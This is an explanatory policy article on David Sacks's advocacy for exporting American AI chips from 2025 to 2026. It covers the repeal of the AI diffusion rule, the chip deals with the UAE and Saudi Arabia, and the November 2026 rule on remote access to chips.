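# David Sacks and US AI chip export policy, 2025 to 2026

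## Sacks's office and his argument for exporting American AI

David Sacks is an American venture capitalist who advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency for the first fourteen months of Trump's second term. He was an early executive of the payments company PayPal, founded the workplace-messaging company Yammer and in 2017 co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast on technology, markets and politics. In Washington he became the best-known advocate of widely exporting AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. He argued that the United States should sell them together with American cloud services and software, so that the rest of the world builds on American technology rather than China's. His opponents, in both parties and in national-security think tanks, saw the chips as a strategic resource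 that the United States should ration.

The quarrel was most intense over the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips; the chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia; and Nvidia's sales to China.

### The posts he held

On 5 December 2024, Trump announced Sacks's appointment to a new post, which the press called "AI and crypto czar". Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* that Sacks would be a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep a private job and serves at most 130 days a year. He could keep his investments without disclosing them publicly, but he had to stay out of matters that could affect them unless he obtained an ethics waiver, which he later did.

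Sacks could serve for more than a year under a 130-day limit because the limit counts days worked, not the length of the appointment, as Bose explained in a Reuters report of March 2026. On 26 March 2026 Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had used up his time. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a body of outside experts that makes recommendations. Trump had promised him the leadership of that council in December 2024. His co-chair, according to The Daily Signal, is Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and the members included Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, the company with the most to gain or lose from chip export rules. In September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI.

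None of these posts gave Sacks the power to issue an export rule or sign a licence. That power belongs to the Commerce Department and, within it, to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). News reports often blur the difference. Bose, for example, wrote that Sacks "presided over a loosening" of the limits on chip shipments to China, though as an adviser he had no authority over them. Commerce and the White House also did not always agree. Early in March 2026, while Sacks was still in office, the press obtained a BIS draft that would have made licensing depend on how much computing power a buyer wanted. An unnamed White House official told the news site Axios that the draft did not reflect the administration's direction "on encouraging export of the American AI stack", and by 13 March the government had withdrawn it, according to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026),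 an analysis from Fudan University in China. Sacks used the same phrase as the official, but that does not show whether he had a hand in the withdrawal. The three cases below therefore separate what he said in public, what he reportedly did inside the government, and who made the decision.

### How the United States controls chip exports

An export licence is the government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer or country. The exporter applies to BIS and states who will receive the chips, where and for what purpose. BIS consults other departments, then approves the application, attaches conditions or refuses. The decision depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the exporter persuades them otherwise, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its facts. Moving from the first policy to the second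 can open a market without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, BIS made this change for certain chips bound for China.

To decide which chips need a licence, the rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

A multiplication followed by an addition, the step that makes up most of a neural network's work, counts as two operations. Nvidia's H200 has a theoretical peak of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same result. Multiplying by bit length is meant to keep a chip from looking stronger or weaker merely because its maker quotes its speed in a different number format.

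The H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet American limits for China, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of about 2,400. The main threshold in the rules since October 2023 has been 4,800, which is about twice the H20's TPP and less than a third of the H200's. The January 2026 policy set separate limits for China. According to Fudan University's analysis, BIS would consider case by case any chip with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but Nvidia's B200, from the more powerful Blackwell generation, exceeds the TPP limit at about 36,000.

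Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, matters more for running AI models than for training them. To train a model, a developer runs many thousands of chips together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its data well. This depends most on how fast the chips do arithmetic. To run the finished model, a chip must read those numbers from memory again and again as it produces each fragment of an answer, so memory speed often limits how fast the model runs. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so it understates how well a chip with a low TPP and fast memory, like the H20, runs models. Every question a customer asks a model uses computing power, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses a great deal. A country short of chips may therefore have too few to train its own models or too few to serve the people who want to use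 them.

### The American AI stack

Engineers call a set of technologies that build on one another a stack. Sacks uses "the American AI stack" to mean US chips, cloud services, models and applications offered abroad together. He argued for exporting it through 2025 on *All-In*, on television and at conferences. His argument has three premises.

Sacks's argument starts from the premise that market share is the measure of the AI race. In his view, the United States will have won if other countries are running American chips and models some years from now, and lost if they are running Huawei's chips and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Evidence that foreign sales bring the seller something lasting, such as revenue that pays for better chips or influence over how other countries secure and govern their systems, would support this premise. It would fail if the decisive military or scientific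 advantages went to whoever had the best models and the most computing power at home, with foreign customers making little difference. The result also depends on whether one counts chips or models, since a data centre in Asia that runs a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips adds to the American share of chips and the Chinese share of models. China is competing in models in its own right. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, noted that Chinese state media said in October 2026 that Beijing had cleared DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, to take their models overseas.

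Sacks also argued that buyers refused American chips will go to Huawei rather than give up on AI, and he pressed this point about the Gulf states around the time of his speech in Riyadh in May 2025. This is the most testable part of his case. It predicts that these governments will sign contracts with Huawei and also receive working systems of comparable size, which is harder. If they instead wait, rent capacity from American cloud companies, or accept American conditions to get the chips, American suppliers lose a sale but not the customer. The prediction depends heavily on how many chips Huawei can make, since buyers can't turn to a supplier with none to spare. A running Huawei data centre abroad would be strong evidence for Sacks's claim, while a signed memorandum with the company would be weak evidence.

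The last part of Sacks's argument is that customers stay. He took this idea from the software business, where developers write for the platform with the most users, users follow the software, and leaving gets harder each year. The obvious example is CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its chips. Engineers have written an enormous amount of AI software for it, and moving to Huawei means adapting that software and learning new tools. According to Fudan University's analysis, officials like Sacks want to strengthen this advantage. Customers who stayed with Nvidia after Huawei offered them comparable chips at a lower price would confirm the claim.

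But this kind of loyalty varies from layer to layer. Replacing a cluster of chips is slow and expensive, while replacing the model that runs on it may take an afternoon. Buyers can also foresee being locked in. The Fudan analysis describes the United States as making itself the gatekeeper of the world's AI infrastructure, and warns of allies forced to choose between "digital sovereignty and access to advanced computing power". A Chinese university has its own reasons to describe US policy this way, but a government in Europe or South-East Asia could reach the same conclusion independently and keep a second supplier as insurance. Customers have more reason to reduce their dependence on the United States the more Washington uses it as leverage.

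The premises support Sacks's argument only in combination. If customers later switch suppliers, this year's market share is a poor guide to who will lead in five years. And the United States can be selective about its customers and still keep most of the market if the buyers it refuses do not go to Huawei.

### The exports programme

The argument became official policy on 23 July 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". The order instructed the Commerce Department to set up what became the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose export packages, and the government helps sell the ones it selects.

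A package has to cover every layer: hardware and data-centre storage, data pipelines and labelling, models, security measures, and applications for particular sectors such as health or farming. Companies choose their own consortium partners and submit the proposal themselves. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) highlights for clients the exclusion of Chinese companies and technologies. According to another law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, the Secretary of Commerce selects proposals after consulting the Secretaries of State, War and Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a list that does not include Sacks's office.

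American diplomats then present the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies as what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu". A chosen consortium gets government advocacy, priority referral for federal financing and faster review of its export licences. But BIS still has to grant each licence, and packages that include controlled chips are subject to the same rules as any other sale.

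The programme moved slowly. Commerce asked the public for comments on 28 October 2025 and later extended the deadline to 13 December (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). It opened the call for proposals on 1 April 2026 and closed it on 30 June. By then companies had filed 78 applications, as the branch of Commerce that runs the programme announced on 6 July (International Trade Administration, 2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, and that officials worried they lacked the staff to carry out the work.

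On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 consortia in the programme, now called the American SI Exports Program because the administration had started calling AI "Super Intelligence". Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Salesforce leads another, with a package that runs on its own cloud architecture and offers both its own models and other companies', according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Sixteen months after the order, the programme had produced a list of approved sellers. Selection does not include a contract, and only contracts would change market share, the measure Sacks proposed for judging the race.

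Applications for a further phase opened on 30 November. It allows "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single deal and need only supply the layers it requires. This is practical and lets smaller companies take part. It also weakens the link between selling American chips and selling American models, on which the stack argument depends, because a buyer can now ask for the chips without the models.

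Before the selections, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) raised a different worry in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft and not as a way of "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". Microsoft and IBM were selling abroad long before 2025. Sales that would have happened without the programme add to its totals but don't win any country away from Huawei, so judging whether the programme works requires looking at countries where the Chinese offer was a serious alternative.

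### Chips are not a standard

Critics of Sacks's policy reply that computing power differs from a technical standard. When another country adopts the internet's protocols, it takes nothing from existing users, and the protocols become more useful to everyone. Advanced chips, they argue, are in limited supply, so sending them to Riyadh leaves fewer for Texas. The chips' American origin also doesn't prevent their owner from training a rival to an American model on them or renting them to a Chinese company.

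The first half of this objection is reflected in a bill in Congress, the GAIN AI Act. According to Fudan University's analysis, the bill would bar chipmakers from exporting chips with a TPP above 4,800 until they had met demand at home. The second half has since found support in the administration itself, through a rule that would be unnecessary if American chips abroad served only America's friends. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries.

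At a conference in Washington in June 2025, Sacks addressed the risk that chips would end up in the wrong hands. He mocked the idea that someone might smuggle them out in a briefcase, saying that the systems are racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, and that an inspector can visit a data centre and count them. This is a fair reply to the fear of theft from large, known sites. It does not address rental, because an inspector counting racks can confirm that the chips are there but cannot tell who is using them over the internet.

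Sacks's best available reply on scarcity follows from his premise about Huawei. If a buyer who is denied American chips can get equivalent computing power from China, withholding the chips does not keep that power scarce and only changes who sells it. This reply holds only as far as Huawei can deliver, and it does not help American customers who are waiting for chips.

After leaving his White House post, Sacks warned more broadly about AI regulation, of which export controls are one part. On 8 June 2026 he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could cost it the lead, Moriarty reported for Fox Business in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). BanklessTimes' *David Sacks* (2026) reported the same warning the next day. The remarks fit his view that Washington's caution endangers the country more than the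 technology does. He told CBS News in September that he thought fears that AI could harm people were "becoming a panic."

In June 2026 Sacks measured the American lead in months, which compares the capability of each side's best models rather than their market share. A country could hold such a lead while selling nothing abroad. A year earlier, at the same Washington conference, he had put China's models three to six months behind, so by his own rough estimates the American lead had grown. A narrow lead is a reason to avoid rules that slow American companies down, but it is equally a reason to be careful about selling chips that might help a competitor make up six months.

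## The end of the AI diffusion rule

The first large test of Sacks's argument was the AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration inherited. BIS had issued the rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. Earlier American controls on AI chips had aimed mainly at China. The new rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, and set out who was exempt, who could expect to get a licence and who could not. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May.

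### Three tiers and a cap

Perkins Coie's client guide, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), describes the rule's three tiers. The first tier included the United States and eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally receive chips without a licence once they had certified how they would use them. The third tier was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, whose buyers faced a presumption of denial. Everyone else was in the second tier, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but also Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel. A buyer's headquarters counted as well as its location, so BIS would have treated a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia as Chinese.

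The rule capped the chips that could be licensed to each middle-tier country at 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to its text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS would presume approval of license applications up to the cap and refuse any beyond it. The cap covered all chips licensed since the start of 2025 and did not reset each year.

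To turn the cap into chips, divide it by the TPP of one chip. For Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

The more powerful B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same cap would have covered only about 22,000 of them, and fewer still of any more powerful chips that followed. A government that gave Washington certain assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 per cent, to the equivalent of 100,000 H200s.

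Two exemptions softened the rule. The first let a buyer outside the third tier receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a licence if the chips came directly rather than through a distributor. That would have covered most universities and ordinary businesses. The second was for companies vetted by BIS. A company based in the first tier could apply to become a "universal validated end-user" and, if it met the rule's security standards, build data centres across the first two tiers without a licence for each shipment. It could keep no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power in the second tier, and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies from the second tier could apply for a narrower approval, one country at a time, with a fixed allocation.

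Under these percentages, the rule left room for a great deal of American computing power in the middle tier, as long as American companies owned it. An approved American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H200s could have placed the equivalent of 70,000 in Malaysia. That is more than Malaysia's whole cap, but *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) explains that approved companies' chips did not count towards the cap. The rule was much harder on a Malaysian or Saudi company that wanted to own a large cluster itself.

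The rule also covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy use it. BIS would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training it had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would have presumed denial for recipients based outside the first tier. Models with published weights were exempt, as were closed models no better than the best published one. Perkins Coie put the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the day, so no existing model exceeded it.

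Under the last provision, first-tier buyers who used the licence exemption had to promise not to rent their chips to customers based outside the first tier for training models of that size. The Biden administration had at least begun to regulate rental, though only for the largest training runs.

### The speech in Riyadh

Sacks made his best-known case against the rule on 13 May 2025 at the Saudi-U.S. Investment Forum in Riyadh, where Trump was starting a tour of the Gulf. He shared the session with Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi communications minister, according to the ministry's *White House AI and Crypto Czar Highlights Saudi-US Partnership in Advancing AI* (MCIT, 2025). Sacks told the audience that the rule "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology". Maccioni, Saba and colleagues, who covered the speech for Reuters, also reported his view that the US policy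 of keeping advanced semiconductors from "countries of concern" was never meant to apply to friends, allies and strategic partners. He saw no risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia and thought there was "a great deal of misunderstanding about the diversion of GPUs". Diversion is the movement of controlled chips from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one.

Sacks's account of the history is only half right. The controls of 2022 and 2023 did aim at China, but the diffusion rule deliberately capped chip exports to the middle tier of countries. BIS wanted influence over where the world's largest computing clusters were built, partly to preserve the American lead and partly to keep powerful systems from dangerous users. Sacks was rejecting that aim rather than correcting a drafting error. His claim about American technology is also more accurate for chips than for cloud services, because the rule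 gave American cloud companies its most generous terms.

Sacks's diplomatic argument against the rule was stronger. The rule capped chip exports to some European Union members but not others, which signalled to friendly governments that Washington trusted them less than their neighbours. It also required American officials' permission for large purchases, while the chip industry said that buyers short of American chips would turn to China. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, quoted Sacks's more general complaint: "Washington wants to control things, the bureaucracy wants to control things."

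It is less clear how much Sacks influenced the decision. He was the administration's most visible critic of the rule, and he used "we" when he announced the decision in Riyadh ("we will be rescinding"). But Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave the order to stop enforcement. The president's travel that week also gave the administration a more immediate reason to act quickly. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that diplomatic concerns played an important role in the reversal, and pointed out that the administration was then negotiating large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The public evidence does not separate the effect of Sacks's argument from that of the president's trip.

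### An announcement, and a repeal eighteen months later

On 13 May, BIS announced the rescission of the rule and told its enforcement officers not to apply it, but left the formal rescission to a later regulation. The announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), also promised a replacement rule. BIS also issued three pieces of guidance, which the law firm Akin Gump describes in detail in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

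In one notice, BIS warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips might be breaking American law, because Huawei had probably designed them with American software or had them made on American equipment without permission. BIS first said in its press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world was a violation, but within days it replaced this with milder wording about "risks". Sacks argued that buyers refused American chips would go to Huawei. Even the milder warning made Huawei a legally riskier choice for those buyers, and it did so without requiring more American sales.

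In another document, BIS listed warning signs of diversion and urged exporters to examine new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of close partners. It added that a customer's reluctance to answer questions might itself be a warning sign. BIS issued this guidance on the same day that Sacks told an audience in Riyadh that people misunderstood diversion.

The remaining document dealt with training AI models for Chinese companies. A supplier might need a licence if it knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The document created no new requirement for ordinary commercial training.

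After the announcement, the diffusion rule stayed on the books but was not enforced, and the government's regulatory agenda carried an entry headed "Rescinding". Exporters went back to the older controls, which by CSET's count required licences for more than 40 countries. The government formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, as part of its rule on remote access. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the repeal's citation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied in the eighteen months between the announcement and the repeal, because some parts had only written earlier BIS guidance into law.

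### Chips that stay put and chips that move

The main objection to dropping the rule was that Chinese companies could get around the ban on sales to China through third countries. A buyer there could ship Nvidia chips on to China, or a data centre could keep the chips and sell computing power to Chinese companies over the internet. The diffusion rule would have made both harder. Large sales to the middle tier would have needed a licence or a vetted buyer, so BIS would have known where the chips were supposed to be, and the caps would have limited how many could be diverted from any one country. After May 2025 a company in Malaysia or Singapore could buy as many as Nvidia would sell it, so long as it was not buying for a forbidden customer.

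A Chinese developer could lawfully rent chips in Johor or Jakarta that it could not lawfully import. BIS did not consider selling computing power through the cloud to be an export, because the hardware stayed where it was. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an opinion that BIS gave in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014.

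Sacks replied in June 2025 that an inspector can count the racks, but this does not address chip rental. Inspection also works poorly for smaller shipments through resellers, because an inspector must first know which warehouse to visit. The evidence since then has largely concerned rental or buyers whose identity was the problem.

Officials writing the rules seem to have doubted early on that counting racks was enough. The BIS draft that the government withdrew in March 2026 revived the diffusion rule's central idea, that quantity matters even when the buyer is friendly, but applied it to buyers rather than countries. The withdrawal further delayed the promised replacement rule. By June the concern had extended to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A subsidiary can own its racks openly in a building that any inspector may visit, and the inspector could find every rack in place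 while the computing power served a company in Shenzhen.

American officials were already investigating Megaspeed, a cloud provider in South-East Asia, in 2025. The Enterprise AI Show's *AI News* (2026) summarised the allegation that the company funnelled Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had looked into the matter and found no sign that chips had been diverted. Whether Sacks's reply holds up in this case depends on whether the chips physically entered China, which the allegation leaves open. If they did, inspections failed to stop what he said they would catch. If Megaspeed kept the chips and rented them to Chinese customers, inspectors counting the chips would have found them all in place, and the arrangement could have been legal before November 2026.

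### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 after reports about, among other things, his connection with an executive tied to Megaspeed. For export policy, the issue was whether the man who had argued most effectively for looser controls had a conflict of interest or had become a security risk. *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) reported that Trump said a push for Huang's return "isn't a bad idea". By 24 November, Trump had pressed Nvidia's board into rehiring him.

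The case against Huang is based on leaks. Sargent (2026), in *Transcript*, an opinion podcast from *The New Republic*, described new ones suggesting that American intelligence officials remained deeply concerned about the threat he might pose to national security. These leaks describe the fears of unnamed officials, and outsiders cannot examine the intelligence behind them. They do not establish that Huang passed anything to China or broke an export rule. *The Enterprise AI Show*, discussing the resignation in mid-November, also treated export violations as something investigators might yet prove. Huang has since testified to Congress, and the title of a 2 December broadcast, *Nvidia CEO Gets Grilled as Bernie Sanders Declares A.I. Emergency* (Hoye, 2026), suggests that the questioning was hostile.

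Sacks defended Huang in public and played down the spying allegations. The television host Joe Scarborough attacked him for it on air, according to Raw Story's *MS NOW's Scarborough blows his top on Trump AI advisor* (2026). Sacks was hardly neutral, since he had built his policy on selling Nvidia's chips and then become co-chair of a presidential council that included Huang. But even if the allegations against Huang are weak, chips may still have been reaching Chinese users through third countries. This would require no spying, only a cloud company with spare capacity and a customer in China, and the law allowed such transactions until that month.

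### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its remote-access rule during the scandal, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response. The scandal may explain the rule's timing, but it hardly explains the contents, since Wiley's lawyers described the rule as "long-awaited" and Morrison Foerster noted that the industry had expected parts of it. BIS (2026) described the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a bureau announcing its own regulation.

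The core of the rule is a new licence requirement based on how the chips are used. Wherever the chips are going, an exporter needs a licence if it knows they will serve a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. At 15,800 TPP a chip, that is about 760 H200s. The limit applies to the combined total for linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below it by spreading a customer across them. It also applies when an owner changes the use of chips it already has. The ultimate-parent test covers the overseas subsidiaries that had caused concern in June.

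The rule restores some of what the administration had thrown out. It puts back in writing the older licence requirements for less trusted countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, for which BIS cited the risk of diversion. That is a considerable concession from an administration whose adviser had called that risk misunderstood. American companies and their subsidiaries can still receive chips in those five countries without this licence if the exporter reports the shipments. The Biden rule similarly treated American cloud companies abroad more favourably than local ones. BIS also kept the old rule's exemption for companies that manufacture or store chips on their way to permitted customers, and its worldwide coverage of foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

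The tiers, the national caps and the control on model weights are gone, however. Poland and Switzerland, which the Biden rule would have limited to 50,000 chips without further assurances, need no licence to buy more unless their data centres serve Chinese customers on a large scale. Sacks has a fair claim to vindication here, because the November rule restricts Chinese access directly and leaves most friendly countries alone, which is roughly what he said in Riyadh the policy had been meant to do. The rule also shows that the administration could have dropped the caps in May 2025 while still stopping Chinese developers from renting American computing power abroad. Instead, it left that option open to them for another year and a half.

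Enforcing the new requirement will take a different kind of inspection from the one Sacks described. The limit depends on who is using the chips, so inspectors must check customer records and corporate ownership. A cloud company may not know who is behind a customer registered in Singapore. The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter knows, which weakens the exporter's incentive to ask careful questions. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's lawyers consider some of BIS's statements about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable. Companies can submit comments on the rule to BIS until 19 January.

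## Chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, Trump announced in Abu Dhabi that the United Arab Emirates would get very large numbers of American AI chips. Sacks, US Middle East envoy Steve Witkoff, and Emirati national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan were with him. Sheikh Tahnoon is a brother of the country's president and controls G42, the AI company that leads the project. Earlier that week, during Trump's visit to Riyadh, Nvidia had announced sales to Humain, a new AI company backed by the Saudi government. Sacks had governments like these in mind when he argued that buyers who were denied American chips would go to Huawei.

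### What the governments agreed

The Emirati plan was for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus, which would be the largest outside the United States, according to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026). Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of its first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, at $30 billion. G42 is building the cluster with American companies including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

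The two governments announced the campus publicly, but the number of chips came from unnamed officials. A September 2025 New York Times investigation by Lipton, Yaffe-Bellany and colleagues reported that American negotiators received a proposal in early May to raise the UAE's supply from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000, with a fifth of them going to G42.

The administration said that in return the Emiratis would spend hundreds of billions of dollars over a decade on American industry, including AI. They agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and to cut their AI ties with China. The White House said they had also promised stronger protections against diversion. But the May agreement was only a framework, and four months later the White House was still discussing the final details.

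The Saudi arrangement began when Nvidia announced that Humain would buy several hundred thousand of its chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s from the Blackwell generation. Humain still needed export licences for them.

The Emirati figure was far above anything the diffusion rule would have allowed. At the B200's rating of about 36,000 TPP:

500,000 × 36,000 = 18,000,000,000 TPP a year

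The proposed 500,000 chips a year would come to about 23 times the rule's cap of 790,000,000 TPP, which was meant to last the whole country three years. This comparison exaggerates the change because the cap did not count chips owned by American cloud companies that BIS had vetted, and such companies were expected to own much of the campus. A closer comparison is G42's share of 100,000 chips a year, which would come to 3.6 billion TPP, about four and a half times the three-year cap. Even this compares a legal limit with a proposal that did not oblige anyone to buy or sell chips.

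### Sacks in the negotiations

Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington in March 2025 and announced afterwards that he had met Sacks to discuss AI "investment opportunities". The White House later described the meeting as one of a series of "meet-and-greets" and said that Sacks joined the chip negotiations only in May. The Times, however, reported that from late April he argued in meetings, at least one of them with Emirati diplomats present, that chip sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited if there were appropriate safeguards.

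Sacks described his position in much the same way in public. On a podcast in May, he said the choice was whether these countries would be "the piggy bank for American A.I. or for Chinese A.I." His argument was thus about investment as well as market share. A Gulf government buys chips, but it also has more than a trillion dollars to invest, and Sacks wanted that money to go into American companies and data centres.

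Sacks's best-known opponent inside the administration was David Feith, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council. Feith was the strongest advocate of tighter limits and wanted to restrict foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. Trump fired him and five colleagues in early April, before Sacks became a central figure in the talks. The firings followed a meeting between Trump and the activist Laura Loomer, who said her objections to Feith had nothing to do with chips.

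Other officials continued to resist. They wanted the UAE to guarantee in advance that it would cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks replied that further demands could sink the deal and that negotiators could settle the security guarantees later. Some of his colleagues complained that his open support for the sale had already weakened their leverage.

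The dissenters had a point, since concessions are harder to win after the president has announced the deal. But the United States still had some leverage after May, because G42 couldn't import the chips without a licence, and Commerce did not grant one for another six months. Sacks's plan to negotiate afterwards was therefore workable. It probably won less than the dissenters wanted, because the known Emirati promise covers AI ties with China, not military exercises.

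The Times also reported that Sacks and Witkoff came to support an Emirati request for a chip factory run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Senior officials opposed the factory, and the final deal did not include approval for it. It would have been hard to reconcile with Sacks's case for exports, because exports keep foreign buyers dependent on the supplier, while an advanced chip factory would have put some of the supply on Emirati soil.

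### From licences to licence-free access

Commerce authorised the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025, hours after Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum. During the crown prince's visit, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would develop a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain. Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its licence covered about 6 per cent of the planned purchase. Even at the rating of the weaker B200, 35,000 chips still come to 1.26 billion TPP, about 1.6 times the basic cap that the diffusion rule would have placed on a whole country's imports.

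BIS went much further for the UAE on 10 July 2026, more than three months after Sacks had left his post. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, allows Emirati government agencies, G42 and G42's cloud company, Core42, to import advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies can also import them into the UAE without one: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence or BIS's approval. BIS also said it intended to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

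The rule moved the UAE into a group of countries made up mostly of NATO members and other close allies. Saudi Arabia is not in the group. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, noted that the UAE is the group's only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which governments coordinate limits on sensitive goods. A former Commerce official told her that the rule would end the administration's internal debate over licences for companies like G42.

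BIS mostly cited trade, Emirati investment in the United States and military cooperation against Iran, including the UAE's help in the war that began in February 2026. Its stated reasons had little to do with Huawei or the American share of the chip market. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the chips as a reward for the UAE's help in the war. The outcome was close to what Sacks had sought, but the reason for it may have been the UAE's role as a military ally.

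### The security objections

G42 had worked with many Chinese technology companies, and the UAE had held exercises with the Chinese military. When Sheikh Tahnoon asked the Biden administration for chips, Alan Estevez, then an under secretary of commerce, recalled telling him, "You're going to have to make a choice." G42 agreed to remove certain Chinese technology and got a small number of chips through a restricted deal with Microsoft. The Trump administration could cite the broader promise, made in May 2025, to cut AI ties with China. A G42 spokesman told the Times that the company was committed to safeguards and auditing.

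This history also counts against Sacks's prediction about Huawei. When Washington withheld most of the chips that G42 wanted, G42 gave up Chinese equipment to get the few on offer. Sacks could reply that Huawei had little to sell abroad at the time and that the Emiratis would eventually have stopped waiting for American chips. His claim would then rest on a forecast of Huawei's supply rather than on the Gulf's past behavior.

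Sacks's point about counting racks to detect diversion is most convincing here, because most of the chips are meant for a few enormous sites with known owners. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the local authorities. The greater danger is chips that pass through the country's ports and warehouses on their way elsewhere, and BIS acknowledged in the July rule that illicit buyers might try to exploit this trading network. BIS also lost a source of information, because G42 no longer has to file the licence applications that showed in advance how many chips it wanted.

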